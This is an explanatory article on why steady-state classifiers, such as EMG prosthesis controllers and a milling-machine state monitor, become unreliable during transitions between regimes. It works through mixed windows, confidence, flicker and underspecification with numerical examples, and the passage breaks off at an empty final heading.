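# Why classifiers trained on steady states become unreliable during transitions

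## What is a steady-state classifier, and why are transitions missing from its training data?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. Its developers collect examples, label each with its correct class, and run a training procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs mostly match the labels. Many classifiers work on continuous sensor data, for instance from a milling machine, a motion sensor on a patient's chest, or electrodes on a forearm. The system being observed spends most of its time in one settled state or another and occasionally moves between them. A steady-state classifier is trained only on examples from the settled periods. In use, it also receives data from the transitions, when its outputs often become uncertain, switch rapidly between classes, or name a class that is not present.

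### From muscle signal to decision stream

A prosthetic hand controlled by muscle signals is a good running example. Electromyography (EMG) measures the electrical activity of contracting muscles, usually through electrodes on the skin. Someone who has lost a hand can still tense the remaining forearm muscles, and different intended movements produce different patterns across the electrodes. In *Analyzing the Impact of Class Transitions*, Raghu, MacIsaac and Scheme (2024) used a fairly typical set-up, though with able-bodied volunteers. Eight electrode pairs around the forearm each took 1,000 readings a second. The classifier had seven classes: bending the wrist, extending it, turning it one way, turning it the other, a chuck grip (thumb against two fingers), an open hand, and no movement.

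A single reading of the EMG signal is nearly useless, because the signal is the sum of many small electrical pulses that arrive at almost random moments. Even a perfectly steady grip produces a jagged trace. The program therefore works on a short stretch of the signal at a time, called a window, and then moves the window forward by a fixed amount, called the step (many papers call it the increment or stride). Raghu and colleagues used windows of 160 milliseconds and steps of 16, so neighbouring windows shared 90% of their data and the classifier made about 62 decisions a second.

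Each window contains 160 readings from each of eight channels, 1,280 numbers in all. The program boils these down to a few descriptive quantities, called features. In this set-up there are four per channel: the average size of the signal, the total distance the trace travels up and down, how often it crosses zero, and how often it turns from rising to falling or back. That makes 32 numbers per window, and the classifier works from these alone. (Some newer classifiers, neural networks especially, take the raw readings and compute their own features.)

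A longer window gives more reliable features, but it also bases each decision on older data, so a prosthetic hand responds more slowly. *A Framework and Call to Action for the Future Development of EMG-Based Input* (Eddy, Scheme and Bateman, 2023) gives 150 to 250 milliseconds as the usual range for prostheses. Programs that recognise walking or sitting from a body-worn motion sensor can respond more slowly, so they often use windows of several seconds.

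For every window the classifier computes one score per class. A common way of turning scores into probabilities, called softmax, raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so that the values are positive and add up to one. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for grip, open hand and rest become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier outputs the class with the highest probability, and that highest probability is its confidence, which is also how Yoneda and Furui (2023), in *Bayesian Approach for Adaptive EMG Pattern Classification Via Semi-Supervised Sequential Learning*, define the term:

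confidence(*x*) = max over all classes *c* of *p*(*c* | *x*)

where *x* stands for the features of the window. With *K* classes the confidence cannot fall below 1/*K*, or about 0.14 for seven. Nor does it measure how well the winning class fits. Lower all three scores in the example by ten and the probabilities stay exactly as they were. Confidence reflects how far one class leads the others, so a window that fits every class badly can still get a high value.

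The classifier's outputs over time form the decision stream, which directly drives the motors in a prosthesis. The class determines which movement the hand makes, and the strength of the muscle signal usually sets the speed. Hariri, Englehart and Scheme (2026) point out in *Is User Calibration Still Necessary for Continuous Myoelectric Control?* that under this kind of control, every misclassified window has a direct and visible effect, such as jitter, overshoot or unintended movement.

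A standard classifier also has no way to abstain. Eddy and colleagues call such a system closed-set, meaning that it always outputs one of its *N* known classes and assumes the user will only ever produce contractions that belong to one of them. The probabilities across those classes add up to one, which leaves no share for "none of these". The "no movement" class is an ordinary class trained on recordings of a relaxed arm, so the classifier assigns doubtful windows to it only if they resemble a relaxed arm or the designer adds a rule that sends them there.

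### Regimes, transitions and unfamiliar inputs

A regime is a period in which the observed system behaves in one settled way that corresponds to one class, such as when a hand holds a grip, a machine cuts at a constant depth, or a patient lies still. A transition is an abrupt or gradual change from one regime to the next, and a transitional input is any input recorded wholly or partly during a transition. Even an instantaneous change produces transitional inputs, because the window briefly contains data from before and after the change.

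EMG researchers use the older terms "steady-state" and "transient" for signals, but they do not all draw the line in the same place. *A New Labeling Approach for Proportional Electromyographic Control* uses "transient" for the rise from rest to the level of the contraction, including the initial burst in which only some of the muscle's motor units (groups of fibres that fire together) are active. The review *Real-Time Hand Gesture Recognition Using Surface Electromyography and Machine Learning* uses it for the change from one gesture to another. For a classifier in daily use, both of these changes and the return to rest count as transitions.

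Han, Liu and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking the Role of Operating Conditions for Learning-based Multi-condition Fault Diagnosis* that most machine-learning methods for diagnosing machinery faults assume that training and test data are independent draws from the same distribution. Roughly, this means that each kind of input should appear in use about as often as it did in training. An input is called out-of-distribution if its kind was absent or nearly absent from the training data.

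Transitional inputs may be unfamiliar to a classifier trained on recordings that leave out transitions, but not all of them are. For example, a hand relaxing from a fist passes through a state very like a weak fist, which the training set may well contain.

### Why the recordings leave transitions out

Transitions are missing mostly because of how people collect training data. EMG recording is usually screen-guided, meaning that participants see a picture of a gesture, perform it, hold it for a few seconds, and then rest. Raghu and colleagues asked participants for four three-second contractions of each class, with three seconds to relax after each one, and did not record during the pauses. The protocol in *Confidence-gated temporal voting for EMG-based prosthetic arm control* includes ten-second sustained contractions with five seconds of rest between them.

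For *A Co-Located sEMG-pFMG Dataset for Hand Gesture Recognition*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) started each recording only after the participant had fully formed the gesture, to exclude transitional signals. The dataset's "dynamic transitions" are arm movements made while the hand holds one gesture. In industry, transitional data is more often missing because factories are reluctant to change speeds and loads just to collect it, so Han and colleagues assume that the training set contains no transitional conditions.

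When a recording does include a transition, analysts often remove it afterwards. Yoneda and Furui had participants hold each motion for seven seconds, then removed the first 10% (0.7 seconds) of every sample to exclude the transition out of rest. *The effects of limb position and grasped load on hand gesture classification* describes keeping only the middle 70% (2.1 seconds) of each three-second contraction. *Surface electromyography evaluation for decoding hand motor intent in children* likewise describes cropping 15% from both ends.

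Trimming by fixed percentages is crude because people do not all start and stop on cue. Hariri and colleagues tried a more careful method in one of their nine controllers. They traced the energy of the strongest channel over time and kept only the training windows from the interval in which that energy exceeded a quarter of its range. They did no such trimming for the other eight controllers, so the practice is common but not universal.

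Transitions are left out because training needs a correct label for every window, and during a transition there may not be one. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *sEMG-Based Motion Intention Recognition for Interactive Upper Limb Nursing Assistance*, kept only the steady part of each contraction because the transitional parts can mix several activation patterns and make the label ambiguous. Hariri and colleagues give a similar reason: residual or rebound muscle activity around the start and end of a gesture often contradicts the label.

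Suppose the picture on the screen changes from "grip" to "open hand". If the participant takes 300 milliseconds to react, then with 16-millisecond steps about 19 windows are labeled "open hand" while the muscles are still gripping. The grip then loosens and the fingers extend until the hand is open, but there is no exact moment when one class becomes the other. Raghu and colleagues say the right label would depend on the previous class, the user's reaction time, and the speed and mechanics of the movement. They add that because joints move continuously while classes are discrete, there may be stretches in which no class applies. A sensor glove or motion-capture system can track the fingers, but its data must be aligned in time with the EMG, and the lag between muscle activity and visible movement varies.

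The difficulty extends beyond muscles. *Siamese Networks for Weakly Supervised Human Activity Recognition* (2023) describes everyday activities as blurring smoothly into each other, with no pause or fixed posture to separate them. Researchers who label such data rely on conventions, which are reasonable but don't establish where walking ended and standing began. *Memory-Augmented LSTM Autoencoder for Unsupervised Activity Recognition with IMU Sensor Fusion* (2026) gives each window the activity of its last sample. According to that paper, earlier work typically used only windows that contain a single activity. In *An Open-Source, Open Data Approach to Activity Classification from Triaxial Accelerometry*, Nikookar, Tian and colleagues (2026) labelled each window with the most recent activity in it, unless they could see a clear transition, in which case they labelled the window as a transition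 and set it aside.

There are also many transitions to record. With *K* classes, the system can leave any of the *K* and enter any of the remaining *K* − 1, which gives *K*(*K* − 1) ordered transitions. The order matters because opening a closed hand is a different movement from closing an open one. Seven classes give 42 transitions, and doubling the classes to fourteen would raise the count to 182. The nine gestures in the dataset of Zhang and colleagues would give 72. Each transition can also happen quickly or slowly, with a strong grip or a light one, so the formula gives the minimum number of cases to record.

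Some training sets include a few of the 42 transitions. Raghu and colleagues had participants start each training contraction from a neutral position and ramp up to a moderate effort, a long-standing practice in the field. Their classifiers were therefore not steady-state classifiers in the strictest sense, because the training data included the six transitions from rest to an active class. The data still lacked the six returns to rest and the 30 direct changes from one active class to another.

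Raghu and colleagues collected all 42 transitions for their separate test recordings, with a new prompt every three seconds. One pass takes 126 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the seven held contractions. At equal time per prompt, recording every transition between *K* classes always takes *K* − 1 times as long as recording the classes themselves. Two minutes is easily managed in a laboratory, but it is a lot to ask of a prosthesis user who needs several repetitions and may have to recalibrate after taking the device off or on another day. Raghu and colleagues doubt that it is clinically practical. The number of transitions is a weak explanation for missing data when a machine alternates between two regimes, because there are only two transitions to record. Labelling seems to be the harder problem, because even unlimited recording time would not remove it.

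### Why ordinary test accuracy hides the gap

Developers test a classifier on recordings held back from training and report the share of windows it labels correctly. This helps detect a classifier that has merely memorised its examples, but it won't reveal a gap that the training and test recordings share, such as missing transitions.

Test data usually lack transitions too, because they come from the same sessions as the training data. Yoneda and Furui trained on the first two of twenty trials and tested on the other eighteen, after trimming the start of every sample in all twenty. For one of their datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained on the first five repetitions of each gesture and tested on the next three. They split the data by whole repetitions so that near-identical windows from one contraction could not land in both sets. The split was sound, but every repetition in both sets was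 a held gesture.

A little arithmetic shows what such a test leaves open. Let *p* be the share of windows in real use that fall in transitions. Then

accuracy in use = (1 − *p*) × accuracy within regimes + *p* × accuracy in transitions

and a test set of held states estimates only the accuracy within regimes. Say that this is 95% and that a tenth of the windows are transitional. Accuracy in use could then lie anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%, and the test would report 95% in every case. More test data of the same kind would only pin down the 95% more precisely. The formula is generous, too, since it assumes that every transitional window has a correct label to score against.

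Nikookar and colleagues excluded transition windows from both training and evaluation. They acknowledge that the resulting estimates may be optimistic for continuous monitoring, where transitions are frequent and unavoidable, and they call this an open problem with all current classifiers.

Online tests, in which a person controls the hand, include transitions because using a hand requires switching between movements. Eddy and colleagues recommend these tests over accuracy on stored recordings wherever possible. But the user responds to each error by correcting for it, so data recorded with one classifier cannot be used to evaluate another. The final score, such as the number of targets reached in time, also does not distinguish errors within regimes from errors during transitions between them.

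## Why does a classifier that is accurate in each regime fail between regimes?

Most classification errors in prosthesis control occur at the transition between classes, according to *A state-based, proportional myoelectric control method*, which tested a myoelectric (muscle-signal-driven) controller that classifies only when it detects a change of state. Transition errors occur because windows recorded around a change can have feature values that no regime produces, and the classifier assigns a class to every input, even one unlike anything in its training data.

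### Windows that straddle a change

Even an instantaneous switch from a grip to an open hand produces mixed windows, which contain data from before and after the change. A sliding window of length *W* takes time *W* to pass the change, and the classifier makes one decision per step *S*, so about *W*/*S* successive decisions rest on mixed windows. Raghu and colleagues used 160-millisecond windows and 16-millisecond steps, which gives about ten such decisions. *Influence of the training set on the accuracy of surface EMG classification* describes windows of 128 readings that move forward by 32, which gives about four.

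The step between windows changes how many windows are mixed, but the time they cover is always one window length. Longer windows therefore prolong the mixed period after each transition. A program that recognises walking and sitting from five-second windows has five seconds of mixed windows after every change. In Raghu and colleagues' test, which gave a new prompt every three seconds, mixed windows would make up about 5% of the stream even if every change were instantaneous.

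The choice of features affects how unusual a mixed window looks. All four features that Raghu and colleagues used are sums or averages over the readings, so a mixed window gets roughly a weighted average of the two regimes' values. Suppose a grip gives signal levels of 10 at one electrode and 2 at another, and an open hand gives 2 and 10. A window that is half grip and half open hand then gives 6 at both. A level of 6 is unremarkable at either electrode, but no settled gesture in the training set gives 6 at both.

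Other features do not simply average. Take the variance, the mean squared distance of the readings from their own mean. Let a share 1 − *α* of the window come from before the change, with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², and a share *α* from after it, with mean *μ* + Δ*μ* and the same variance. The mean of the whole window is *μ* + *α*Δ*μ*. The earlier readings lie on average *α*Δ*μ* below this mean, and the later ones (1 − *α*)Δ*μ* above it. Both offsets add to the variance:

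window variance = *σ*² + (1 − *α*)(*α*Δ*μ*)² + *α*((1 − *α*)Δ*μ*)² = *σ*² + *α*(1 − *α*)(Δ*μ*)²

With *σ*² = 1 and Δ*μ* = 4, every window inside a regime has a variance of about 1, while a window split evenly across the change has a variance of 5. A window with only a tenth of its readings from the new regime has a variance of 2.44. If the window holds 160 independent readings, the variance of a pure window fluctuates by only about 0.11 by chance, so even the first mixed window is far outside the range of the training set.

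The variance example applies to signals whose mean differs between regimes, such as the current drawn by a machine's motor. An EMG signal swings around zero whatever the hand is doing, so Δ*μ* is close to zero and the variance of a mixed window is roughly a weighted average of the two regimes' variances. A neural network that takes the raw readings has a different problem, because a mixed window contains a join between two patterns and no training window contained such a join.

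Research on image classifiers has run into the same geometry from another direction. Mixup is a training technique that creates artificial examples by averaging pairs of real ones. Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc (2023), in *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration*, assume that each class occupies its own bounded region of the input space and show that any two classes contain points whose average lies in neither region. The average may land in the region of a third class or in no class's region at all. They also prove a lower bound on the probability that the mixture's true label differs from the one mixup assigns:

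probability of a wrong label ≥ min(*λ*, 1 − *λ*) × *D*/*R*

Here *λ* is the mixing share, *D* the distance between the two classes, and *R* the largest distance between any two inputs. The bound is highest for an even mixture and rises with the distance between the classes. When features are averages over a window, a window that spans two regimes is nearly such a mixture. This suggests that windows split evenly between two very different regimes carry the greatest risk. However, Bouniot and colleagues did not study windows, and their bound gives only a minimum.

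### Slow changes, overshoot and direction

Real changes take time, which extends the period when the window contains transitional data. If a hand needs 300 milliseconds to open, a 160-millisecond window contains some transitional data for 460 milliseconds, or about 29 decisions.

The features don't necessarily move in a straight line from one regime to the other during a transition. *Exploring the EMG transient* uses the sequence in which muscles activate to tell hand gestures apart, which can work only if muscles start at different times, in an order that depends on the gesture. Suppose a grip settles at a level of 10 on both of two electrodes, and the muscle under the first electrode leads both when the hand closes and when it relaxes. Closing then passes near (8, 2), because the first muscle activates earlier, and relaxing passes near (2, 8), because it quiets earlier. If another gesture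 has a strong first channel and a weak second one, the hand will briefly resemble that gesture while closing but not while relaxing, so a classifier can fail during a transition in one direction and still be accurate in the other.

Overshoot takes the input beyond the steady grip level. A contraction may begin with a burst that exceeds the level at which it settles, so a grip that settles at 10 might first peak at 14. A classifier can behave quite differently on inputs beyond the steady level than on inputs between rest and grip.

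### Two regimes and the gap between them

Training adjusts a classifier based only on its outputs for the training examples. Its outputs for other inputs depend on the type of model and the details of training.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves that training data alone cannot guarantee a classifier's accuracy on a region of inputs that occur in use but never in training. The proof compares two worlds with identical training data, where the correct labels are opposite in that region and the same everywhere else. Because the data are identical, training must produce the same classifier in both worlds, and that classifier is wrong in the region in at least one of them. More data from outside the region doesn't change this. A guarantee needs an assumption that doesn't come from the data, for example that the correct label changes exactly once, halfway along the path. Such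 assumptions are often reasonable.

A small example shows what a classifier typically does in the gap. There is one feature, *x*. In regime A its values follow a normal distribution with mean −3, in regime B one with mean +3, both with variance 1, and the regimes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of B as

*P*(B | *x*) = e^(−(*x*−3)²/2) / (e^(−(*x*−3)²/2) + e^(−(*x*+3)²/2)) = 1/(1 + e^(−6*x*))

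Inside the regimes, this classifier is right 99.87% of the time. Between them, its confidence is below 95% only where *x* is within 0.49 of zero, about 16% of the path from one mean to the other. At *x* = 0.5, its confidence in B is already 95%, although *x* is 2.5 standard deviations below B's mean and only 0.6% of B's values are that low. The confidence is high because the formula uses only the ratio of the two fits. Both classes fit badly, but A's mean is even further away, at 3.5 standard deviations, so B fits about 20 times better than A.

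The formula is correct if every input comes from inside regime A or regime B. In that case, 95% of the inputs at 0.5 come from B. Transitional inputs come from inside neither regime, so the 95% figure doesn't apply to them.

Moving the two means closer together or further apart changes the picture a great deal:

| Class means | Accuracy within regimes | Share of the path with confidence below 95% | Density of training data at the midpoint, relative to a class mean |
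|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and +1 | 84% | all of it | 107% |
| −3 and +3 | 99.87% | 16% | 2% |
| −5 and +5 | above 99.9999% | 6% | 0.0007% |

Once the low-confidence stretch is shorter than the path between the means, the share of the path it covers is inversely proportional to the square of the distance between them. So a classifier that does better on an ordinary test has low confidence over a smaller share of the gap, and less training data in the gap. If the feature crosses at constant speed in 300 milliseconds, the low-confidence stretch lasts about 49 milliseconds with means at ±3, which is three decisions if the classifier makes one every 16 milliseconds. With means at ±5, it lasts 18 milliseconds, or roughly one decision.

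The example is simple, but linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a common method in EMG research, also produces probabilities of this form because it models each class as a normal distribution with the same spread. *Two ways to improve myoelectric control for a transhumeral amputee* is a case study of a man whose LDA classifier was trained without transient signals. Recognition could be poor when he switched between motions, which frustrated him because he thought the prosthesis was out of control.

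### How a third class gets in

During a transition, a classifier with two classes can only be wrong by choosing the wrong one of the two. With more classes, it can also make a third-class error (some papers write "tertiary class error"), which means it outputs a class other than the old regime, the new regime, or rest.

Take two features and three classes whose values scatter around A = (0, 0), B = (6, 0) and C = (3, 2), with variance 1 in each direction and no correlation. All three are equally common. The system moves in a straight line from A to B and never enters regime C. Halfway, at (3, 0), the squared distances to the three means are 9, 9 and 4. Under a normal distribution each class fits in proportion to e^(−*d*²/2), where *d* is the distance, which gives 0.011 for A, 0.011 for B and 0.135 for C. Dividing by the sum yields

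*P*(C) = 0.135/(0.011 + 0.011 + 0.135) ≈ 0.86

and about 7% each for A and B. The classifier outputs C for 28% of the path, from 2.17 to 3.83 on the first axis. If the crossing takes 300 milliseconds, that is 83 milliseconds, or about five decisions in a row for a movement that the user never intended.

The error depends on whether part of the path is closer to the third class than to either of the classes at its ends. With C at (3, 3), the three classes are equally probable at the midpoint. With C at (3, 4), its probability there drops to 1.5%, and with C at (3, 1), it rises to 96%. The error therefore has little to do with how well the classifier separates A, B and C, which it does quite well here. With seven classes, one of them rest, there are 90 combinations of a pair of regimes and an active third class that might lie near the path between them. Not all 90 will cause errors, since real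 classifiers use many features and a third class has more room to lie away from the path. But the developer did not choose the positions of the classes with transitions in mind.

Some third-class errors are arguably correct outputs. A patient who gets up from bed passes through a sitting posture, but if the labels go straight from "lying" to "standing", the output "sitting" is scored as an error, even though the signal at that moment may match that of a seated person. In the numerical example, the output C is wrong because the point (3, 0) only resembles C.

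### Flicker

Real features scatter from window to window, unlike the smooth paths in the examples so far. If the system with class means at ±3 is exactly at the midpoint, with the same scatter as inside a regime, half of the windows fall on A's side of the boundary and half on B's. The classifier's decisions then jump between A and B, which is called flicker.

Most of these decisions have high confidence. Confidence is 95% or lower only within 0.49 of zero, and the scatter has a standard deviation of 1, so about 62% of the windows are classified with more than 95% confidence. These windows split evenly between A and B. With means at ±5, their share rises to 77%. Flicker can thus consist largely of confident decisions that contradict each other.

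Overlap between windows slows the flicker without removing it. When neighbouring windows share 90% of their data, they also share most of their noise, so the output tends to stay on one class for several decisions before switching. Slow transitions cause more flicker than fast ones because more windows fall near the boundary. If a hand stops half open, the output may flicker for as long as the hand stays there.

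A classifier that treats each window separately cannot use the direction of movement to choose between classes. Betthauser, Krall and colleagues (2019), in *Stable Electromyographic Sequence Prediction During Movement Transitions using Temporal Convolutional Networks*, give this lack of context as part of the reason for erratic output between classes. In their data from nine volunteers, however, the four most stable classifiers were more accurate inside regimes than during the movement itself but somewhat less stable. The difference in stability was not statistically significant, and they suggest that some instability comes just before the movement, as the muscles activate, or just after it. This would fit the account above, because they defined transitions by the speed of the joints, and a muscle signal can approach a boundary while the hand is still at rest.

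### Why equally accurate classifiers disagree

The training data don't determine exactly where in the gap between regimes the boundary should be. With means at ±3, one classifier might put it at −0.5 and another at +0.5. Both are right 99.7% of the time inside the regimes and disagree on only about 0.6% of inputs there, but they disagree on a sixth of the path between the means. With means at ±5, the boundaries could be at −2 and +2, and both classifiers would still be 99.9% accurate inside the regimes while disagreeing on 40% of the path.

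D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied this problem across many kinds of model in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. One of their simplest examples is an epidemic. The growth rate can be estimated from early case numbers. It depends on how fast the disease spreads and how long people stay infectious, but many combinations of the two give the same growth rate, so models that fit the early data equally well can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

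They also trained 50 copies of one image classifier that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. When the photographs were heavily pixelated, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs that shows familiar objects in varied settings, pairs of copies disagreed on 51% of images, compared with about 25% of ordinary test images of the same kinds of object. On the full ordinary test set, they disagreed on 16%. Some of the gap between 25% and 51% must arise because the copies make far more errors on ObjectNet, which leaves more ways to disagree.

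Later work has found the same pattern in other fields and given some idea of what reduces it. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted a speech recogniser six times with different seeds. The six versions' word error rates spanned 0.04 percentage points on held-out speech of the kind used for training, but 8.57 points on a different speech collection, where the version that had scored best on the familiar speech scored worst. Increasing the training data from 100 to 460 hours of the same clean speech made the spread between seeds 1.37 times larger. Using 960 hours of more varied recordings mostly reduced the spread but did not eliminate it, and Ginjala and colleagues could not establish whether the quantity or the variety mattered more. The larger spread at 460 hours suggests that longer recordings of held gestures may not settle how a classifier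 behaves between them.

None of these experiments involved transitions, so they support the argument only by analogy. The closest direct evidence comes from Raghu and colleagues, who found that offline metrics computed from the training data correlated with performance in steady states but not in transitions. We would expect this result if the training data don't determine how a classifier behaves between regimes.

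A good result at transitions from one trained classifier may therefore be luck. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) argues more generally that high performance on unfamiliar inputs may be accidental when a problem is underspecified. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) adds the variation between random seeds to a statistical test for medical-imaging models and finds that this raises the evidence needed to claim that one model outperforms another. Anyone comparing two methods on transitions should therefore train each several times.

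### Beyond the regimes

Overshoot carries the input past the known regimes. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a theorem relevant to this case for ReLU networks, a very common kind of neural network. Each internal unit in a ReLU network outputs zero if its input is negative and otherwise passes the input on unchanged. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of regions and uses a linear formula to compute the class scores in each.

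An input multiplied by a larger and larger factor eventually enters a region that it never leaves. In that region, each class's score changes at a constant rate as the factor grows, and one class almost always has the highest rate. That class's lead grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1 even as the input becomes less like the training data. For example, if the scores of two classes grow at rates of 2 and 1, the lead is 1 at a factor of 1 and 5 at a factor of 5, and the confidence rises from 73% to 99.3%.

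Hein and colleagues also showed that some classifiers do become uncertain far from their training data. A radial basis function network computes its scores from the distances between the input and stored training points. When the input is far from all of these points, the scores approach zero, so each of the *K* classes gets a probability of about 1/*K*.

*Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) extends the theorem to models that learn from many related tasks, and reports that limiting behaviour appears at practical distances, such as a few years beyond the available data. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) cautions that people often overstate such results, which are specifically about ReLU networks. The theorem also assumes that inputs can grow without bound. Hein and colleagues note that it therefore does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values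 have a maximum. It also does not directly apply to sensors with a limited range.

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that neural networks' outputs tended towards a constant as inputs became less familiar, in experiments on eight image and text datasets. For a classifier, this constant is roughly the frequency of each class in the training data, so with seven equally common classes, confidence would fall towards 0.14. They attribute this to unfamiliar inputs producing weaker activity in the network's later layers, which lets fixed terms learned in training dominate the output. They found exceptions, including inputs designed to fool the network, and do not claim to know exactly when the pattern holds.

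The two results are compatible because one describes a mathematical limit and the other a tendency at the distances found in real datasets. During overshoot, confidence could plausibly rise when all signal levels grow together, since the theorem describes this kind of scaling. Neither result establishes what happens between two regimes. A transitional input combines two familiar patterns, so it may well produce strong activity in the later layers, in which case the outputs may not drift towards the class frequencies. We don't need extrapolation theory to explain the case with means at ±3, because its confident outputs occur between the training data of the two classes, a short distance from the boundary.

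### Three causes of error

Errors around transitions have at least three causes, and a single wrong output may have more than one of them.

The first cause is unfamiliar input, which has a correct class but resembles nothing in the training data. For example, the burst at the start of a grip clearly belongs to the grip class, but a classifier trained only on held grips may output something else. Suitable training examples could correct this.

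Sometimes there is no single right label. In *Merging Subject Matter Expertise and Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Wang, Qamsane and colleagues (2021) used recordings from a milling machine, whose cutter first enters the metal and then cuts steadily. They observe that this change is so gradual that a range of points around the one they marked would be valid transition points. A test that uses only the marked point will count errors against a classifier that switches elsewhere in that range, even though its labels are valid. More data would not settle where the change falls, so people have to agree on a convention or add a separate class for the transition.

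Delay produces errors even when the input is familiar and the label is clear. If a change is instantaneous and a classifier always names the regime that fills most of a 160-millisecond window, it switches 80 milliseconds after the change. About five decisions are wrong if the correct label is the current state, but the same outputs contain no errors if each window is labeled with the regime that fills most of it. Smoothing adds to the delay. *Influence of the training set on the accuracy of surface EMG classification* describes a majority vote over the latest six decisions, which together draw on about 280 milliseconds of data.

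Betthauser and colleagues distinguish lagging errors, leading errors and true classification errors. In lagging and leading errors, the output switches cleanly to the right class but too late or too early, while in a true classification error the output is a movement the user did not intend. Ordinary accuracy counts all three the same way. They labeled the data using sensors on the hand and wrist, and marked a class as starting once a joint had moved more than halfway from its rest position to its limit. Muscles act before joints move, so a classifier that responds promptly to the muscle signal can be counted as early even when it has made no mistake.

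### Ambiguous or unfamiliar?

One could object that a transitional input is merely ambiguous, not out-of-distribution, because it resembles two known classes.

When the regimes overlap, a confidence of 50% at the midpoint is correct and gives a usable warning. With means at ±1, the training data cover the midpoint slightly better than the class means. For example, two machine speeds may be so close that their vibration readings overlap. Training on transitions would add little in this case, because the training data already include many examples with these feature values.

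When the regimes are far apart, inputs between them are much better described as out-of-distribution than as ambiguous. Suppose regimes A and B have means at −5 and +5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The midpoint is five standard deviations from both means, so practically no training examples lie near it. Yet the classifier is uncertain only in a narrow strip around the midpoint. At *x* = 0.3, its confidence in B is already 95%, although *x* is 4.7 standard deviations from B's mean.

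Some inputs are both unlike the training data and ambiguous. The evenly mixed window with a variance of 5 resembles no training window, and no fact makes it more "old regime" than "new regime". In the three-class example, however, the point halfway between A and B appears neither unusual nor ambiguous. It lies two standard deviations from C's mean, and about 14% of C's examples are at least that far out, so the point's feature values are ordinary for C. The output, at 86% confidence, does not look ambiguous either. A method that checks only for unusual values would probably miss this point. Adding transitions to the training set would give the classifier examples with similar features but different labels, which it could separate only with more information, such as what came before the window.

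Published observations rarely isolate one cause. Wang and colleagues report that a plain classifier became more uncertain near transition points, and they attribute this to training it only on steady-state classes. They may well be right, but the classifier also received mixed windows and gradual changes without a sharp boundary, and either can lower confidence on its own. Betthauser and colleagues trained their classifiers on three minutes of free movement that included transitions, yet those that classified each window separately still gave erratic outputs between classes. Missing examples therefore cannot be the whole explanation in that experiment. They may be part of it, because the set-up allowed 27 combined positions of hand and wrist, hence 702 ordered transitions, and three minutes can cover only some of them. A cleaner test would be to train the same classifier once with transitions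 and once without, keeping the test windows and labels fixed.

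## What happened when a steady-state classifier monitored a milling machine?

Wang and colleagues ran a partial version of this test. They trained one neural network on the settled states of a milling machine and a second system on both settled states and transitions, then ran both on the same five recordings. The two systems differed in more than their training data, so differences in their results may not be due to the training data alone.

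A milling machine removes metal with a rotating cutter. Wang and colleagues wanted to track how the cutter and the workpiece were interacting at each moment, because fault-finding software must match each stretch of a signal to a part of the cut. The machine's program lists the commanded movements but not when the cutter touches metal, so they inferred the state from the current drawn by the motor that turns the cutter.

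### Four states in a motor current

The recordings come from NASA's *Milling Wear* (2025), a public collection that a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, provided for the study of tool wear. *A Survey on Proactive Customer Care* (2021) describes it as 167 cuts in 16 cases, with each case following a tool from new to worn. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* that the cutter was 70 millimetres across, had six cutting inserts and turned 826 times a minute. Each cut has 36 seconds of signal at 250 readings a second, or 9,000 readings.

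Wang and colleagues divided every cut into four states, which they used as classes: no interaction, entry, constant milling and exit. The states always occur in this order, and the three transitions are the changes from one state to the next. Entry and exit are unusual as regimes because the contact between cutter and metal changes throughout. Other researchers discard them, including Chen and colleagues, who worked with a different milling dataset and kept one second from the stable part of each pass to avoid the effects of entry and exit.

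The change from entry to constant milling is the hardest to locate, perhaps because the cut widens slowly just before it. If the round cutter meets the straight edge of a block at least as wide as itself, at the slower of the two feed rates in the collection (0.254 millimetres per turn), it advances 3.5 millimetres a second and takes ten seconds to reach full width. It cuts 44% of its full width after one second and 87% after five, so the last five seconds add only 13%. When the cutter breaks through the far edge of the block, the width drops to 56% within a second. If the current roughly follows the width of the cut, it changes sharply at the start of both entry and exit but levels off at the end of entry.

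### Trouble near the changes

Wang and colleagues call the plain steady-state classifier the baseline. It is a convolutional neural network, which slides small learned filters along the signal to pick out local patterns. The network takes a window of 400 readings (1.6 seconds, or about 22 turns of the cutter) and outputs one of the four states.

Within the states, the classifier did about as well as Wang and colleagues' own system. Near the transition points, its uncertainty grew and it often misclassified the state, and it could not detect the transitions consistently. Wang and colleagues give no figures for any of this, such as confidence values or an error rate near the transitions, and they don't list the wrong classes. The network might have confused entry with exit, since both involve partial contact, but their description doesn't settle whether it did. The study is therefore good evidence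 that the failure occurred on this machine, but it gives little indication of how large the failure was.

Many studies of machine states do not describe how a classifier behaves during transitions. In *Random Forest on an Embedded Device for Real-time Machine State Classification*, Küppers, Albers and Haselhoff (2019) identified whether a milling spindle was standing still, turning freely or cutting, with an average accuracy of 96%. Most of the errors were spread evenly over the recording time, and accuracy rose to 99.8% when they required more than one consecutive prediction before changing the output. Because their recordings left out changes of state, neither figure measures how the classifier would perform as the tool enters the metal.

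### From scores to permitted changes

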